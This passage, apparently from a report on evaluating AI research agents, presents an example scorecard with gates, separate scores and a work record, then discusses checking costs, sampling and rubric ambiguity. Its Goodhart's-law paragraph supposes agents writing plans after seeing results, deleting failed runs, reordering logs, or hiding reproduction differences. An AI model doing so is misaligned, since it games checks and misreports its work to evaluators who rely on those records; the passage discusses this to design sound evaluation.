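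Here is how a one-page record might look for the invented project. Suppose the first submission failed because the models on the new schedule had trained for longer, so the laboratory ran each schedule twenty times with equal training and revised the paper.

| Item | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Gates** | | |
| Equal training times | Code and logs | Pass (failed in the first submission) |
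| Test data kept out of training and tuning | Code and data | Pass |
| Main result traceable to its runs | Provenance records | Pass |
| All final runs reported | Logs and paper | Pass, 40 of 40 |
| **Separate scores** | | |
| Effect on the error rate | Hidden test | 19.3% against 20.0%, a gain of 0.7 points (95% interval 0.3 to 1.1) |
| Survival of the idea | Proposal and results | Method unchanged, but the gain is a third of the two points predicted |
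| Novelty | Ten closest papers | One similar schedule, which the paper cites and tests |
| Use of the literature | Cited sources | 27 of 30 citations support their sentences |
| Promised revisions | Replies, logs and final paper | 4 of 5 made; no test on a second model size |
| Slides | Comparison with the paper | 5 of 7 claims and limits kept; the headline gives the best run |
| Importance | Three independent experts | 3, 4 and 6 out of 10 |
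| **Record of the work** | | |
| Budget | Bills and logs | 1,200 processor-hours and $350 of model use |
| Attempts | Logs | 40 final runs, 65 pilot runs and three abandoned schedules |
| Human help | Messages and edits | Five hours; a researcher noticed the unequal training times |

The first submission would have stopped at the gates, and the evaluator would have recorded the reason and given no further scores. After the correction, the main claim holds, but the effect is much smaller than the original two points. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best of twenty runs will have an error rate of about 18.0%. The slides could therefore still report 18%, which would be accurate for one run. Since each artifact has its own score, the evaluator can accept the paper and send back the slides.

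There is no overall grade. An engineer might adopt the schedule for its 0.7-point gain and ignore the low ratings for importance. Someone deciding whether to let the agent work alone should look at the last row, since the agent missed a basic fault in its own experiment. The three abandoned schedules also matter for judging the agent, but they don't bias the hidden test result as long as the laboratory rejected them using other data.

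The scorecard covers the five qualities that *AutoResearch AI* proposes evaluating: novelty, validity, impact, reliability and provenance. Its last part follows Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, who recommend that evaluators report starting help and resources alongside the outcome, and keep failed runs as well as successful ones.

### The costs

Checking a project can cost more than producing it. Kong and colleagues put the cost of The AI Scientist's early papers at roughly $15 each, while *PaperBench*'s automated judge costs about $66 per submission, although the two tasks differ. Running experiments again is often the largest expense. In the conference audit, limits on time or resources prevented full reproduction of 68 of the 133 results. Expert time is even harder to expand, and experts must choose the scorecard's gates, judge importance and settle disputes.

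Sampling can reduce the work of evaluating a system rather than a particular paper. Suppose 20 of a system's 100 papers have a serious fault. An evaluator who picks ten at random and examines them thoroughly has about a 90% chance of including at least one faulty paper. Finding one would be enough to reject a claim that the system is always reliable, but it wouldn't identify the other faulty papers. Quick checks, such as looking up references, can still cover all 100.

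Developers will tune their systems to the scorecard once they know it. Kong and colleagues warn about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimise for it. An agent that loses points for lacking a plan could write one after seeing the results, and an agent that loses points for failed runs has a reason to delete them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the conditions, as *Into the Unknown* does, and keep the test data and spot checks hidden. The evaluator should also keep the log, so that the agent can't change the order of events.

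The scoring rules can be unclear even to the people applying them. *RECLAIM* acknowledges that two parts of its rubric conflict, so an auditor could give the same run 0 or 1 depending on which part it followed. The rubric usefully gives credit for honest failure. When the original evaluation code doesn't exist, an agent that rebuilds the procedure in good faith, runs all of it and openly reports a different result gets 5 points, compared with 7 for a near-reproduction. Without such a rule, the agent would have more reason to hide the difference.

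The hardest harm to measure is the loss of valid work that doesn't follow the expected route. For years, researchers in the Geometric Complexity Theory programme tried to separate the permanent from the determinant with tools from algebraic geometry. Anthropic's proof uses almost none of those tools. A rubric based on that programme would have given the proof few points for its method, although the theorem is correct. Moshkovitz similarly expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture to use a different, more natural construction than the one in OpenAI's paper. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using process records to look for specific faults, such as leaked test data or missing runs, and by giving no points for resemblance to a method an expert would have chosen.
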